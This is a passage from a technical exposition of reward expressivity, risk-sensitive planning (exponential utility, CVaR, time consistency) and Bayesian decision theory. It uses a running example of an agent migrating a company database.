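Each row is a special case of the one above it, except when γ(t) = 0, which means that nothing after step t counts. The last row suits chess, where only the final position matters, but not figure skating. The function φ, called a potential, gives each state a number.

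Potentials also help in designing intermediate rewards. As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, extra rewards for progress can change which behaviour is best unless they are differences in potential. Suppose the agent earns €25 for each copy it makes, making a copy costs €20, and deleting one costs nothing. It can then gain €5 each time it makes and deletes a copy. With a potential, it would lose the €25 when it deleted the copy.

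### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from the tasks that a designer might have in mind for a given environment. They considered three ways to specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length

In the strict version, a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. The looser version lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. A reward expresses an ordering of policies if their values follow that order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do.

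Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of task, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. Abel and Ho's later summary extends the result for acceptable policies to every finite environment, which is too strong because a reward can single out any set of actions in an environment with only one state.

Some failures concern situations that never arise. Suppose the owner wants the agent to call an administrator if the new server catches fire, but fires cannot start in the model. A policy that ignores fires then has the same value as one that calls the administrator. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies that produce the same histories are equally good. This assumption is reasonable if the model accurately represents what can happen.

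The more troublesome failures concern combinations of choices. Suppose an owner has two databases, one for customers and one for orders, and the agent moves the customer database first. The owner accepts moving both by day or both by night, but no mixture. The state records only which databases the agent has already moved. Let d₁ and n₁ be the rewards for moving the first database by day and by night, and d₂ and n₂ those for the second. The four policies have these returns:

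| Policy | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| both by day | d₁ + γd₂ | yes |
| both by night | n₁ + γn₂ | yes |
| day, then night | d₁ + γn₂ | no |
| night, then day | n₁ + γd₂ | no |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to d₁ + n₁ + γd₂ + γn₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable mixtures. Let M be the highest return that any policy achieves. If both acceptable policies achieve M, the returns of the mixtures also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so each must equal M. An agent that maximizes reward therefore has no reason to avoid the mixtures, whatever the four rewards and the discount are.

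The looser version fails too, because the sums could not be equal if both acceptable returns were higher than both of the others. Each policy here produces exactly one trajectory, so the argument also applies to orderings of policies and of trajectories.

Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their temporal indifference axiom, under which an earlier step can reduce or remove the advantage of one future over another but cannot reverse it. The owner's preferences violate this axiom. After a day move, the owner prefers a second day move to a night move, but has the opposite preference after a night move.

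A small change to the task makes it easier. If the owner rejects only two night moves, a reward of 1 for each day move gives the acceptable policies returns of 2, 1 and 1 (with γ = 1) and the unacceptable one a return of 0. This satisfies the looser version, but it also makes the agent prefer two day moves, a preference the owner never expressed. The strict version still can't be satisfied, because making the three acceptable returns equal requires d₁ = n₁ and d₂ = n₂, and then two night moves earn the same return.

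### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also developed algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that there is none. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, because it is the sum of each reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. The requirements on the rewards are therefore linear equations and inequalities, which the algorithms can solve with standard linear programming.

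For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm has three steps:

1. It lists the neighbours of the set, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. It requires all acceptable policies to have the same value and each neighbour to have a value at least ε lower.
3. It looks for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, it returns those rewards, and otherwise it reports that none exist.

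The neighbours are enough because a planner can turn any policy into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state. A series that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour before entering it.

In the day-or-night case, both mixtures are neighbours. With γ = 1, the algorithm requires

- d₁ + d₂ = n₁ + n₂
- d₁ + n₂ + ε ≤ d₁ + d₂
- n₁ + d₂ + ε ≤ d₁ + d₂

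Adding the two inequalities and using the equation gives 2ε ≤ 0. The algorithm therefore reports that no reward exists.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but the task can take a lot of space to write down. With two actions and 20 states, an owner might have to rank more than a million deterministic policies. The algorithm must also be free to use any number as a reward. If rewards can take only a few values, such as 0 and 1, finding them is NP-hard.

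Abel and colleagues tested how common the failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Random sets are weak evidence of how often the failures affect tasks that people want done, but the experiment shows that they also occur outside specially constructed cases.

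The right reward also depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A company that tunes a reward on a test server may therefore need a different one for the real server, even if the task is the same.

### Putting the past into the state

The owner of the two databases can solve the problem by recording the first choice in the state. The model then has two states, "customer database moved by day" and "customer database moved by night", instead of the single state "customer database moved". The agent receives a reward of 1 if the second move matches the first and 0 if it doesn't. With γ = 1, both acceptable courses of action have a return of 1 and both mixtures have a return of 0.

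This adds a third state in which the agent has to choose and doubles the number of policies from four to eight. Four of the eight are acceptable, because an agent that moves the first database by day never uses its instructions for the state after a night move.

The general principle is the subtraction that turned utilities of whole histories into step rewards. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to show that any reward for a whole trajectory is a sum of step rewards if each state identifies the complete sequence that led to it. Recording everything is rarely practical, so the cost depends on how much of the past the owner's preference involves. The table gives the number of states in which the agent has to choose a time of day:

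| What the owner requires | What the state records | 2 databases | 10 databases | 20 databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing about combinations | number of databases moved | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| all moves at the same time of day | also the first choice | 3 | 19 | 39 |
| as many day moves as night moves | also the number of day moves | 3 | 55 | 210 |
| any other condition on the sequence | every choice so far | 3 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

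A planner has to compute a value for each of these states, and a learning agent needs experience of them. If the agent's best action depends on the record, the agent must also be able to observe it. But the owner rarely has to write out the larger model by hand. A reward machine, one of the methods that Subramani and colleagues compare, keeps the record with a small automaton like those of Rahmani and colleagues. The automaton's state determines which rewards apply at each step. For the day-or-night task, it only has to store whether the agent has moved a database yet and, if so, at what time of day.

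The same repair works for some objectives that depend on the spread of total reward, if the state also records how much reward the agent has collected so far.

### Other ways of stating objectives

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective by asking, for every pair, whether one can express every ordering of policies that the other can. They considered only policies that depend on the current state. Each of the methods below has gaps:

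| Objective | How it scores a policy | Something it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected discounted sum | both moves by day or both by night |
| Reward machine | the same, with a finite memory of the past | a score that jumps when the policy changes very slightly |
| Temporal logic | probability that a formula is true | a strict ranking of three policies when nothing is left to chance |
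| Long-run average reward | average reward per step, in the limit | a difference that affects only the first steps |
| A number for each whole trajectory | expected value of that number | a target probability, with no credit for exceeding it |

The jump in the second row can arise from a simple goal such as "make a backup eventually". An agent with a 0.1% chance of making a backup each day will almost surely make one eventually, so temporal logic gives it the full score of 1, while an agent with no chance scores 0. With a reward of 1 for the first backup and γ = 0.99 per day, the slow agent has a value of only about 0.09, and this value falls smoothly to 0 as the daily chance does. The discounted reward would be a better fit for a company that needs its backup this month.

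Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives in reinforcement learning and conclude that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. Abel and Ho make a similar point about average reward, which is harder to compute than discounted reward.

A reward function also ranks every pair of policies, because it gives each policy a number. It therefore sets an exchange rate even between outcomes that the managers could not compare, such as exposing customers' addresses and closing the shop for a day, and the agent will act on that rate.

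Many companies would rather set a limit than an exchange rate, for example the lowest cost with at most a 1% chance of losing the data. Researchers call a problem of this kind a constrained MDP. Bowling and colleagues show that its objective can violate the independence axiom, and the database example can too. Leave the cost of a loss out of the bill, since the limit deals with it. The backup plan, at €30 and a 0.1% risk, then beats the direct move, at €10 and a 2% risk, because the direct move exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out its plan or a specialist does the job for €100 without any risk:

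- backup plan or specialist: €65 on average, with a 0.05% chance of loss
- direct move or specialist: €55 on average, with a 1% chance of loss

Both options are within the limit, so the direct move now wins. The coin toss has reversed the order, which independence forbids.

Lexical priority keeps independence and gives up continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem. Without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers, and a later number counts only if all the earlier ones are equal. If preferences are also memoryless, each step has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the multiplier. The paper also proposes a "Safety First" axiom, under which any lottery with a chance of a single disastrous outcome, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. Two numbers are then enough, one for safety and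 one for everything else. According to the paper, the best policies under such an objective keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary MDPs, unlike those of constrained MDPs.

If the company gave data safety this kind of priority, it would choose the backup plan, but it would also have to pay any price to reduce the chance of loss from 0.1% to 0.09%. Cost would matter only when plans had exactly the same chance of loss, which is rare when the probabilities are estimates.

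## Attitudes to risk in planning

A company can be cautious without giving the safety of its data absolute priority. A risk-averse company accepts a higher average cost, up to a limit, to reduce the chance of an €810 bill. A risk-neutral company considers only the average, and a risk-seeking one accepts a worse average for a chance of an unusually good result. *Utility-Based Planning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) describes a robot competition in which only first place counts. A robot slightly slower than its rivals does better there with a plan that is slower on average but sometimes very fast. The relevant attitude is the company's, which may differ from that of the language model inside the agent.

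### Three ways to represent caution

The first way is a curved utility function. Let C be the total cost of a plan. The exponential utility function is

u(C) = −e^(kC),

where k is above 0 and sets the degree of caution. Each further euro lowers utility by more than the one before. The certainty equivalent, the sure cost that is exactly as bad as the lottery, expresses the result in euros:

CE = (1/k) · ln E[e^(kC)].

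With k = 0.003 per euro, a coin toss between paying €0 and paying €100 is as bad as a sure cost of €54. The plans for the database come out as follows:

- direct move: 10 + (1/0.003) · ln(0.98 + 0.02 · e^2.4) ≈ €71
- backup first: 30 + (1/0.003) · ln(0.999 + 0.001 · e^2.4) ≈ €33

Another way is a risk measure, a rule that computes a number directly from the distribution of costs. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the lowest cost that a plan stays within with a probability of at least 1 − α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give the standard formula:

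CVaR(C) = min over t of [t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α].

For the worst 5% of cases, this gives

- direct move: (0.02 × 810 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = €330
- backup first: (0.001 × 830 + 0.049 × 30) / 0.05 = €46

The company can also cap the probability of a bad result, as in a constrained MDP. The planner then minimizes E[C] among plans with P(C > c) ≤ δ.

| Measure | Direct move | Backup first | Choice |
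|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | €26 | €30.80 | direct |
| Certainty equivalent, k = 0.003 | €71 | €33 | backup |
| VaR at 5% | €10 | €30 | direct |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | €330 | €46 | backup |
| Chance of paying over €100 | 2% | 0.1% | backup under a 1% cap, direct under a 5% cap |

VaR at 5% favours the direct move because it leaves out the worst 5% of cases, which include losing the data. The VaR would still be €10 if losing the data cost €8 million. A cap on the probability that the cost exceeds a limit also takes no account of the size of the excess.

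CVaR has the opposite weakness. Shapiro and Li prove that adding an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough cost can raise CVaR by any amount while hardly changing VaR. If the backup plan also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a €1 million lawsuit, its CVaR rises from €46 to more than €2,000. The result then depends mainly on a probability that the company can barely estimate, though some researchers consider this sensitivity an advantage because large losses ought to count.

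More caution does not always favour the backup. With exponential utility, the backup plan is better when k is between about 0.0007 and 0.15. Below that range, the choice depends almost entirely on the average, which is better without the backup. Above it, the choice depends almost entirely on the worst outcome, which is €830 with the backup and €810 without it, so a planner that compared only worst cases would skip the backup. CVaR also favours skipping it if the company looks only at the worst 0.1% of cases.

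All these measures treat the 2% and the 0.1% as known. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes chance within a known model from ignorance about which model is right. Robust planning handles this ignorance by choosing the plan with the best average outcome under the least favourable plausible model. Suppose the chance of loss is between 1% and 5% for a direct move and between 0 and 0.2% after a backup. The highest plausible average costs are then €50 and €31.60, so a robust planner makes the backup even if it is neutral about chance. Rigter warns that robust planning can sacrifice performance in most cases to guard against a very unlikely one.

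### Why exponential utility suits planners

The Bellman equation works only if the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A curved utility function threatens this, since it applies to the total cost, including what the agent has already spent. Exponential utility avoids the problem. If the agent has spent w and will spend a further C, then

E[e^(k(w + C))] = e^(kw) · E[e^(kC)].

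The factor e^(kw) is the same for every option, so it cannot change their order. Ronald Howard and James Matheson used this fact in 1972 to plan in MDPs with exponential utility. It also means that adding €100 to every outcome of a lottery raises its certainty equivalent by exactly €100. According to Koenig and Simmons, only linear and exponential utility functions have this property.

Let V(s) now be the lowest certainty equivalent that the agent can achieve from state s. The Bellman equation becomes

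V(s) = min over a of (1/k) · ln Σ T(s′ | s, a) · e^(k(c + V(s′))),

where c is the cost of the step from s to s′. With a copy in place, the move has a certainty equivalent of €13.32. Adding €20 for the backup gives €33.32, the same as the calculation for the whole plan.

Exponential utility also fits Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's formula for memoryless preferences. If we shift the utility so that a history without costs has utility 0, a step with cost c has the multiplier e^(kc). This multiplier is above 1 whenever c is positive, so Bowling and colleagues' discounts, which never exceed 1, cannot represent it.

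For risk-seeking agents, Koenig and Simmons turn the problem into one of maximizing the chance of success. They multiply the probability of each result by a factor that shrinks as the result takes more time or other resources, and assign the remaining probability to a dead end. Suppose a gripper takes one minute to try to stack a block, succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise drops the block on the table. If each minute halves the utility, the new probabilities are 5% for success, 45% for a drop and 50% for the dead end. Any planner that maximizes the chance of reaching the goal in this new problem maximizes expected utility in the original one. For risk-averse agents, the factors are above 1 and the products are no longer probabilities. The same equations work, but the planner has to check for plans with infinite expected disutility, because the equations can give a finite value for them.

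Such plans can look quite ordinary. Liu and Koenig (2008), in *An Exact Algorithm for Solving MDPs under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives*, describe the owner of a house with termites who has three options and can keep trying until one works:

| Option | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Average cost until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the house yourself | $100 | 25% | $400 |
| Hire a professional | $1,000 | 95% | $1,052 |
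| Sell and buy a termite-free house | $10,000 | 100% | $10,000 |

Their exponential utility function has a coefficient of about 0.003 per dollar, almost the same as in the database example. Home treatment fails with probability 0.75, and each failure multiplies the disutility by about 1.35. The product of these numbers is about 1.01, which is greater than 1, so the contributions of longer runs of failures to the expected disutility grow without limit. The same happens with the professional, where the product is 0.05 × 20.2, also about 1.01. The best policy is then to spend $10,000 on another house. A coefficient that seems reasonable for bills of €800 can therefore lead to absurdly cautious choices for bills of a few thousand.

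Koenig and Simmons remark that an agent that cares only about its final wealth can go by the average if it repeats a gamble often enough. An agent with exponential utility cannot, because the certainty equivalents of independent costs add up. A thousand direct moves have a certainty equivalent of about €71,000 and a thousand moves with backups about €33,000, and the difference per move stays the same however many moves the agent makes. Under CVaR, the advantage of backups shrinks with repetition and eventually reverses. For ten thousand moves, the average total cost over the worst 5% of cases is below €290,000 for direct moves and above €310,000 with backups.

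### Keeping track of past costs

With other utility functions, the best action can depend on what the agent has already spent. Suppose the company's disutility is the square of the total cost. An agent that has spent w then compares plans by

E[(w + C)²] = w² + 2w · E[C] + E[C²].

The average of C² is 13,220 for the direct move and 1,588 for the backup plan. The backup plan wins on this term, but the direct move has a lower average cost by €4.80, which matters more as w grows. The two plans are equally good at

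w = (13,220 − 1,588) / (2 × 4.80) ≈ €1,212.

Even with the servers in the same state, an agent should make a backup if it has spent nothing, but move the database directly if it has already spent €2,000. An agent can therefore safely ignore sunk costs only if its utility function is linear or exponential.

In a risk-seeking example from Koenig and Simmons, the disutility is the square root of the total cost. The agent can pay 0.48 for certain or take an even chance of paying 0.10 or 1.00. It takes the gamble if it has already spent 0.10, but chooses the sure cost if it has spent 1.00. Koenig and Simmons also warn against replacing each action's cost with its utility and adding the results. For example, if disutility is the square of the cost, adding the disutilities of a €20 backup and a €10 move gives 400 + 100 = 500, but the disutility of the €30 total is 900.

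The planner can instead treat the agent's wealth w as part of the state. If U is the utility function for final wealth, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, w) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, w − c), with V(s, w) = U(w) in goal states.

Because there may be infinitely many possible amounts of wealth, *Risk-Sensitive Planning with One-Switch Utility Functions* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) develops functional value iteration, which stores a function of wealth for each state instead of a single value and updates these functions in each round of the calculation. For the company with squared costs, the function for "no copy yet" would equal the value of the backup plan until past spending reaches €1,212 and the value of the direct move after that. *Functional Value Iteration for Decision-Theoretic Planning with General Utility Functions* (Liu and Koenig, 2006) extends the method to every utility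 function that straight-line segments can approximate, with or without exponential tails.

The one-switch functions of the 2005 paper have the form

U(w) = w − D · γ^w, with D above 0 and γ between 0 and 1.

One-switch utility functions combine linear and exponential utility. They describe people who are cautious when poor and nearly risk-neutral when rich. As a person's wealth rises, their preference between any two options switches at most once. In one of Liu and Koenig's examples, a game-show contestant can leave with $500,000 or accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $1 million or $32,000. With the parameters Liu and Koenig use, the contestant should leave if their wealth is below about $1.35 million and gamble if it is above that.

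With another one-switch utility function, the homeowner with termites should treat the old house up to twice and buy the new house only if both treatments fail. This plan has an expected utility of roughly −17,000, compared with roughly −21,000 for buying at once. After the second failure the old house is still infested, as it was at the start, but the owner now buys the new house instead of treating the old one again because of the $200 already spent.

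Functional value iteration usually approaches the correct values without reaching them, but the 2008 algorithm finds them exactly for one-switch functions. At very low wealth, one fixed action per state is optimal. The algorithm starts there and works towards higher wealth, finding each wealth level at which another action becomes better.

### Plans that the agent later rejects

Shapiro and Li call a policy time consistent if, at every later stage and given what has happened so far, the rest of the policy is still optimal. An agent whose choices depend on past spending can meet this condition, because it can decide in advance what to do after each amount spent. But an agent that optimizes conditional value at risk (CVaR) may reach a situation and no longer prefer what it had planned to do there.

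Suppose the company needs to move its database only if the old server fails an inspection. There is a 5% chance that it fails, and otherwise there is nothing to pay. The company wants the lowest CVaR over the worst 5% of cases:

| Plan if the server fails | CVaR before the inspection | CVaR after a failed inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Direct move | €26 | €330 |
| Backup first | €30.80 | €46 |

Before the inspection, the worst 5% of cases are exactly those in which the server fails it. CVaR is therefore the average cost of the move in those cases, and the direct move is better. After a failed inspection, CVaR averages only the worst 5% of those same cases, and the backup plan is better. An agent that recalculates at this point will reject its own plan, even though the plan already allowed for a failed inspection.

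This reversal violates the independence axiom, because the plans share the 95% chance of paying nothing. An agent that maximizes expected utility never reverses its preference this way, but people make a similar reversal in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

CVaR also leaves out the other 95% of cases. An agent that wasted €5 every time the server passed the inspection would still have a CVaR of €26. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and proposes choosing the one with the best average.

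### CVaR at every step

A planner can restore time consistency by applying CVaR at each step instead of to the total:

V(s) = min over a of CVaR(c + V(s′)).

Researchers call this a nested risk measure. In the inspection example, the backup plan is worth €46 after a failed inspection. It is also worth €46 before the inspection, because a failed inspection makes up all of the worst 5%. The agent plans to make a backup and still prefers to do so later.

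However, the nested values no longer measure what the company asked for. The direct move has a nested value of €330 before the inspection, although its cost averages only €26 over the worst 5% of cases. The €330 is an average over the worst 5% of the worst 5%, or one case in 400. A third step of this kind could narrow the average to one case in 8,000.

The nested value also depends on when the agent learns each outcome. If a single draw settled both the inspection and the move, the direct plan would have the same possible costs with the same probabilities, but its nested value would be €26. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, criticize nested measures because they are usually a poor approximation of the measure the user wants and because they depend on more than the distribution of the total.

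Time inconsistency has no simple fix. Shapiro and Li report that, within the standard class of risk measures that includes CVaR, only the average and the worst case can be built step by step from measures of the same class. They also show that whether a policy is time consistent depends on how the agent measures risk at later stages. Under mild conditions, they can construct later measures that make a given policy time consistent, as long as no other policy is uniformly better. Calling a policy "time consistent" is therefore informative only if the measures used to judge it are also specified.

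### A decomposition that fails

The agent in the inspection example could keep to its original plan by adjusting its risk level. After a failed inspection, every remaining case belongs to the original worst 5%, so the agent should then average over 100% of them, and the direct move stays best.

Yinlam Chow and colleagues published a planning method based on this idea in 2015. The method adds the current risk level to the state and updates that level after each event. A risk level lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can divide its range into small steps more easily than an unlimited range of costs. Several later planning methods and work on automated vehicles adopted the approach.

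*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can fail however finely the planner divides the risk level. The counterexample involves only one decision. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of winning 100. In the second, it receives 10 and has no choice. The agent aims to maximize its average reward over the worst half of cases.

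If the agent plays safe, the worst half consists of the cases in which it gets 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half contains all the losses of 50 and some of the rewards of 10:

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

The decomposition reaches CVaR in another way. Let q be the share of the worst half that comes from the first state. For a fixed policy, the decomposition computes a value for each q and takes the lowest, which gives the correct CVaR:

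| q | Value if the agent gambles | Value if it plays safe | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The lowest values are −14 for gambling and 0 for playing safe. But the published method picks the better action separately for each q and then takes the lowest of the resulting values, which is 4. No policy achieves this, because the agent has to choose one policy before q is fixed. The two actions tie at q = 0.6, so an agent that follows the method may gamble and get a CVaR of −14.

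Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition is correct for evaluating a policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. They prove that a similar decomposition of VaR does find the best policy. It takes a maximum over the ways of dividing up the risk, which the planner can swap with the maximum over actions.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) examines the cause of the failure. The calculation weights the possible next events at each step, but there may be no single weighting of complete histories that agrees with all of these step-by-step weights. When there is none, the calculation can overestimate a policy's CVaR, though it never underestimates it. The paper also presents an MDP in which no single policy is best for every initial risk level, even if its actions can depend on the current level. A company therefore cannot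 count on training one agent and choosing its degree of caution at deployment. Godbout and Durand recommend training for a specific risk level instead.

Planners that track accumulated cost avoid this problem. Once t is fixed in the CVaR formula, the agent only has to minimize the average amount by which the total cost exceeds t. This is an ordinary expected-utility problem with a kinked utility function, which functional value iteration can handle. The planner then looks for the best t. Both steps are minimizations, so their order makes no difference. In the inspection example, the best t is €0, and an agent that stores this value will carry out the direct move as planned. If the agent instead recalculated CVaR after the failed inspection, it would still reject that plan, so the company has to decide whether the agent may recalculate.

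### Planning for every degree of caution

Tracking the total cost can be slow when many different totals are possible. Marthe and colleagues return to exponential utility and compute the best policy for every value of k. They use the entropic risk measure, which is another name for the certainty equivalent under exponential utility. Because the measure's coefficient is hard to interpret, they let the user set a level for VaR or CVaR, or a limit on the total cost. They then use the entropic policies to approximate that goal.

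The best policy stays the same over whole ranges of k and changes only at a finite number of breakpoints. Marthe and colleagues call the resulting list of policies and ranges the optimality front. For the database it has three ranges:

- k below about 0.0007: direct move
- k from about 0.0007 to 0.15: backup first
- k above about 0.15: direct move

The algorithm uses the gap between the best action and the next best to calculate how far it can change k without changing the policy, so it doesn't have to solve the problem again for many nearby values of k. In problems with randomly drawn rewards and probabilities, each breakpoint (a value of k at which the policy changes) almost surely changes the action in only one state at one time step.

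The link to CVaR is an upper bound called entropic value at risk (EVaR). For costs,

VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR = min over k of [CE + ln(1/α) / k], where CE is the certainty equivalent at k.

At the 5% level, EVaR is about €703 for the direct move and €457 for the backup plan. These values are far above the CVaR values of €330 and €46, but they rank the plans in the same order. Marthe and colleagues expect the bounds to be tighter when large losses are rarer and rewards take many different values, which is also when tracking the total takes the most computation. Since the front is a finite list, a planner can also calculate the actual CVaR of each policy on it and choose the best. That policy may still fall short of the overall optimum, which can depend on past costs.

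### Hierarchical plans with uncertain costs

Many practical planners break a large task into smaller ones instead of searching through individual actions. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the developer supplies methods for doing this. The task "move the database" could have one method that moves it directly and another that makes a backup first. The planner applies methods until only executable actions remain.

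Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello's *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022) found that existing HTN planners either gave each action a fixed cost, maximized the chance of success, or maximized the chance of staying within a cost limit. Their framework gives each action a probability distribution over costs, represents the attitude to risk with a utility function, and ranks plans by expected utility. One example is a building that can use local renewable energy or buy electricity from suppliers, when both the weather and market prices are uncertain. They also suggest how developers could adapt existing planners under simplifying assumptions.

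With exponential utility and independent costs, the planner can choose a method for each subtask separately, because the total certainty equivalent is the sum of the subtasks' certainty equivalents. Two direct moves then have a certainty equivalent of about €142. But if both databases are on the same faulty disk, a single failure could destroy both. If there is a 2% chance of losing both and no chance of losing only one, the average cost is still €52, but the certainty equivalent rises to about €429. The planner can account for this only if the model represents the disk as a shared cause, because each move's own cost distribution is the same in both cases.

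## The premises of Bayesian decision theory

An agent may not know relevant facts about the world, such as whether two databases share a faulty disk. A preference model ranks the possible consequences but does not supply their probabilities. In Bayesian decision theory, these probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief, which it updates on evidence. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

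A weaker form of the theory uses only a preference ordering, without numerical utilities. Together with probabilities, the ordering ranks one lottery above another only if, for every outcome, the first has at least as high a chance of producing that outcome or a better one. The direct move is more likely to reach A, the best outcome, but the backup plan is more likely to reach B or better, so the ordering doesn't rank them. Such pairs become more common as the number of outcomes grows. If two lotteries over the same n outcomes are drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike, the chance that the ordering ranks them is 2/n, which is a half for four outcomes and a tenth for twenty.

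### Savage's theorem

Savage's theory derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In this theory, a state is a way the world might be that the agent cannot influence, an outcome is what finally matters to the agent, and an act assigns an outcome to every state.

Suppose that some old program may still rely on the database's present location, without anyone having noticed. The company puts the chance of such a hidden dependency at 10%. If there is one, the direct move loses the data 20% of the time and the backup plan 1% of the time. If there is none, neither plan ever loses data. The overall risks are then 2% and 0.1%, as before. The average costs are:

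| | Hidden dependency (10%) | No hidden dependency (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct move | €170 | €10 |
| Backup first | €38 | €30 |

An observer could find the 10% by offering the company a choice between two bets. One pays €100 if there is a hidden dependency, and the other pays €100 if a ticket drawn at random from 100, numbered 1 to 100, is no higher than n. If the company is indifferent between the bets at n = 10, its degree of belief in a hidden dependency is 10%. Savage defined comparative belief through such choices, so an agent considers one event more likely than another if it would rather stake a prize on the first.

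His six axioms make such bets consistent with each other and with all the agent's other choices:

1. The agent's ordering of acts is complete and transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, replacing that shared outcome with another shared outcome does not change their order. This is the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence.
3. The agent ranks outcomes in the same order in every state that it considers possible.
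4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
5. The agent is not indifferent among all acts.
6. If one act is better than another, the agent can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one part, even to a disaster, leaves the order as it was.

Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks acts by

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), where the sum covers every state s.

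Here f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The preferences determine the probabilities P uniquely and the utilities u up to the choice of zero point and unit.

The states should be ones whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent does. Suppose a modeller instead uses "the data survive" and "the data are lost". The direct move costs €10 instead of €30 in the first state and €810 instead of €830 in the second. It is €20 cheaper in both, so the sure-thing principle seems to favour it however much a loss costs, but this ignores that making a backup changes the probabilities of these states. A hidden dependency is a better choice of state because it exists or doesn't exist whatever the agent does. But the modeller has to judge this before applying the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a weakness, since the theorem was supposed to reveal the agent's beliefs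 and here relies on some of them.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem by using the probability of each result given the act. Planners do the same when they use the transition probabilities of an MDP. In Jeffrey's theory, however, preferences usually don't determine a unique probability function. Two functions can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two events is more likely.

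### What a scan is worth

The agent can run a scan before it chooses. The scan flags 90% of systems with a hidden dependency and 10% of clean ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a dependency after a flag is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%.

A scan that finds nothing reduces it to 0.01 / 0.82, or about 1.2%. The best plan depends on the result:

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance of a dependency | Direct move | Backup first |
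|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 18% | 50% | €90 | €34 |
| No flag | 82% | 1.2% | €11.95 | €30.10 |

The agent should make a backup if the scan raises a flag and otherwise move the database directly. Its average cost is then 0.18 × €34 + 0.82 × €11.95, or €15.92. Without the scan, its best plan is the direct move, which costs €26 on average. The difference, about €10, is the value of information, and it is the most the company should pay for the scan. A perfect scan would be worth €13.20.

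Information has value only if it could change the choice. The backup plan is the better choice when the chance of a dependency exceeds 13.2%. If the scan flagged 70% of clean systems instead of 10%, a flag would raise that chance from 10% to only 12.5%. The agent would learn something but would move the database directly either way, so the scan would have no value.

The original scan is also worth about €10 to a cautious company, but for a different reason. With exponential utility and k = 0.003, the company would make a backup if it had no scan. The scan lets it skip the backup 82% of the time, which lowers its certainty-equivalent cost from about €33 to about €23. The company can value asking its managers a question in the same way, where the unknown is their preferences.

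In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. The agent could ignore the evidence and act as it would have without it, so being able to respond cannot lower its expected utility. The proof assumes that the agent updates by conditionalization, which means that its degree of belief in a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equals its earlier degree of belief in that hypothesis given the evidence.

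An agent that plans to update in another way will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose it thinks a dependency is 50% likely if the scan raises a flag, but plans to assign only 30% after seeing the flag. Before the scan, it will pay €50 for a bet that pays €100 if there is a dependency, with a refund if there is no flag. After a flag, it will sell the same bet for €30, losing €20. Before the scan, it will also pay €3.60, which it considers fair, for a bet that pays €20 if there is a flag. Across all these bets, the agent loses €3.60 whether or not there is a flag.

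Conditionalization also has a limit. If the agent starts by giving a dependency a probability of zero, no scan can ever raise it.

### Completeness

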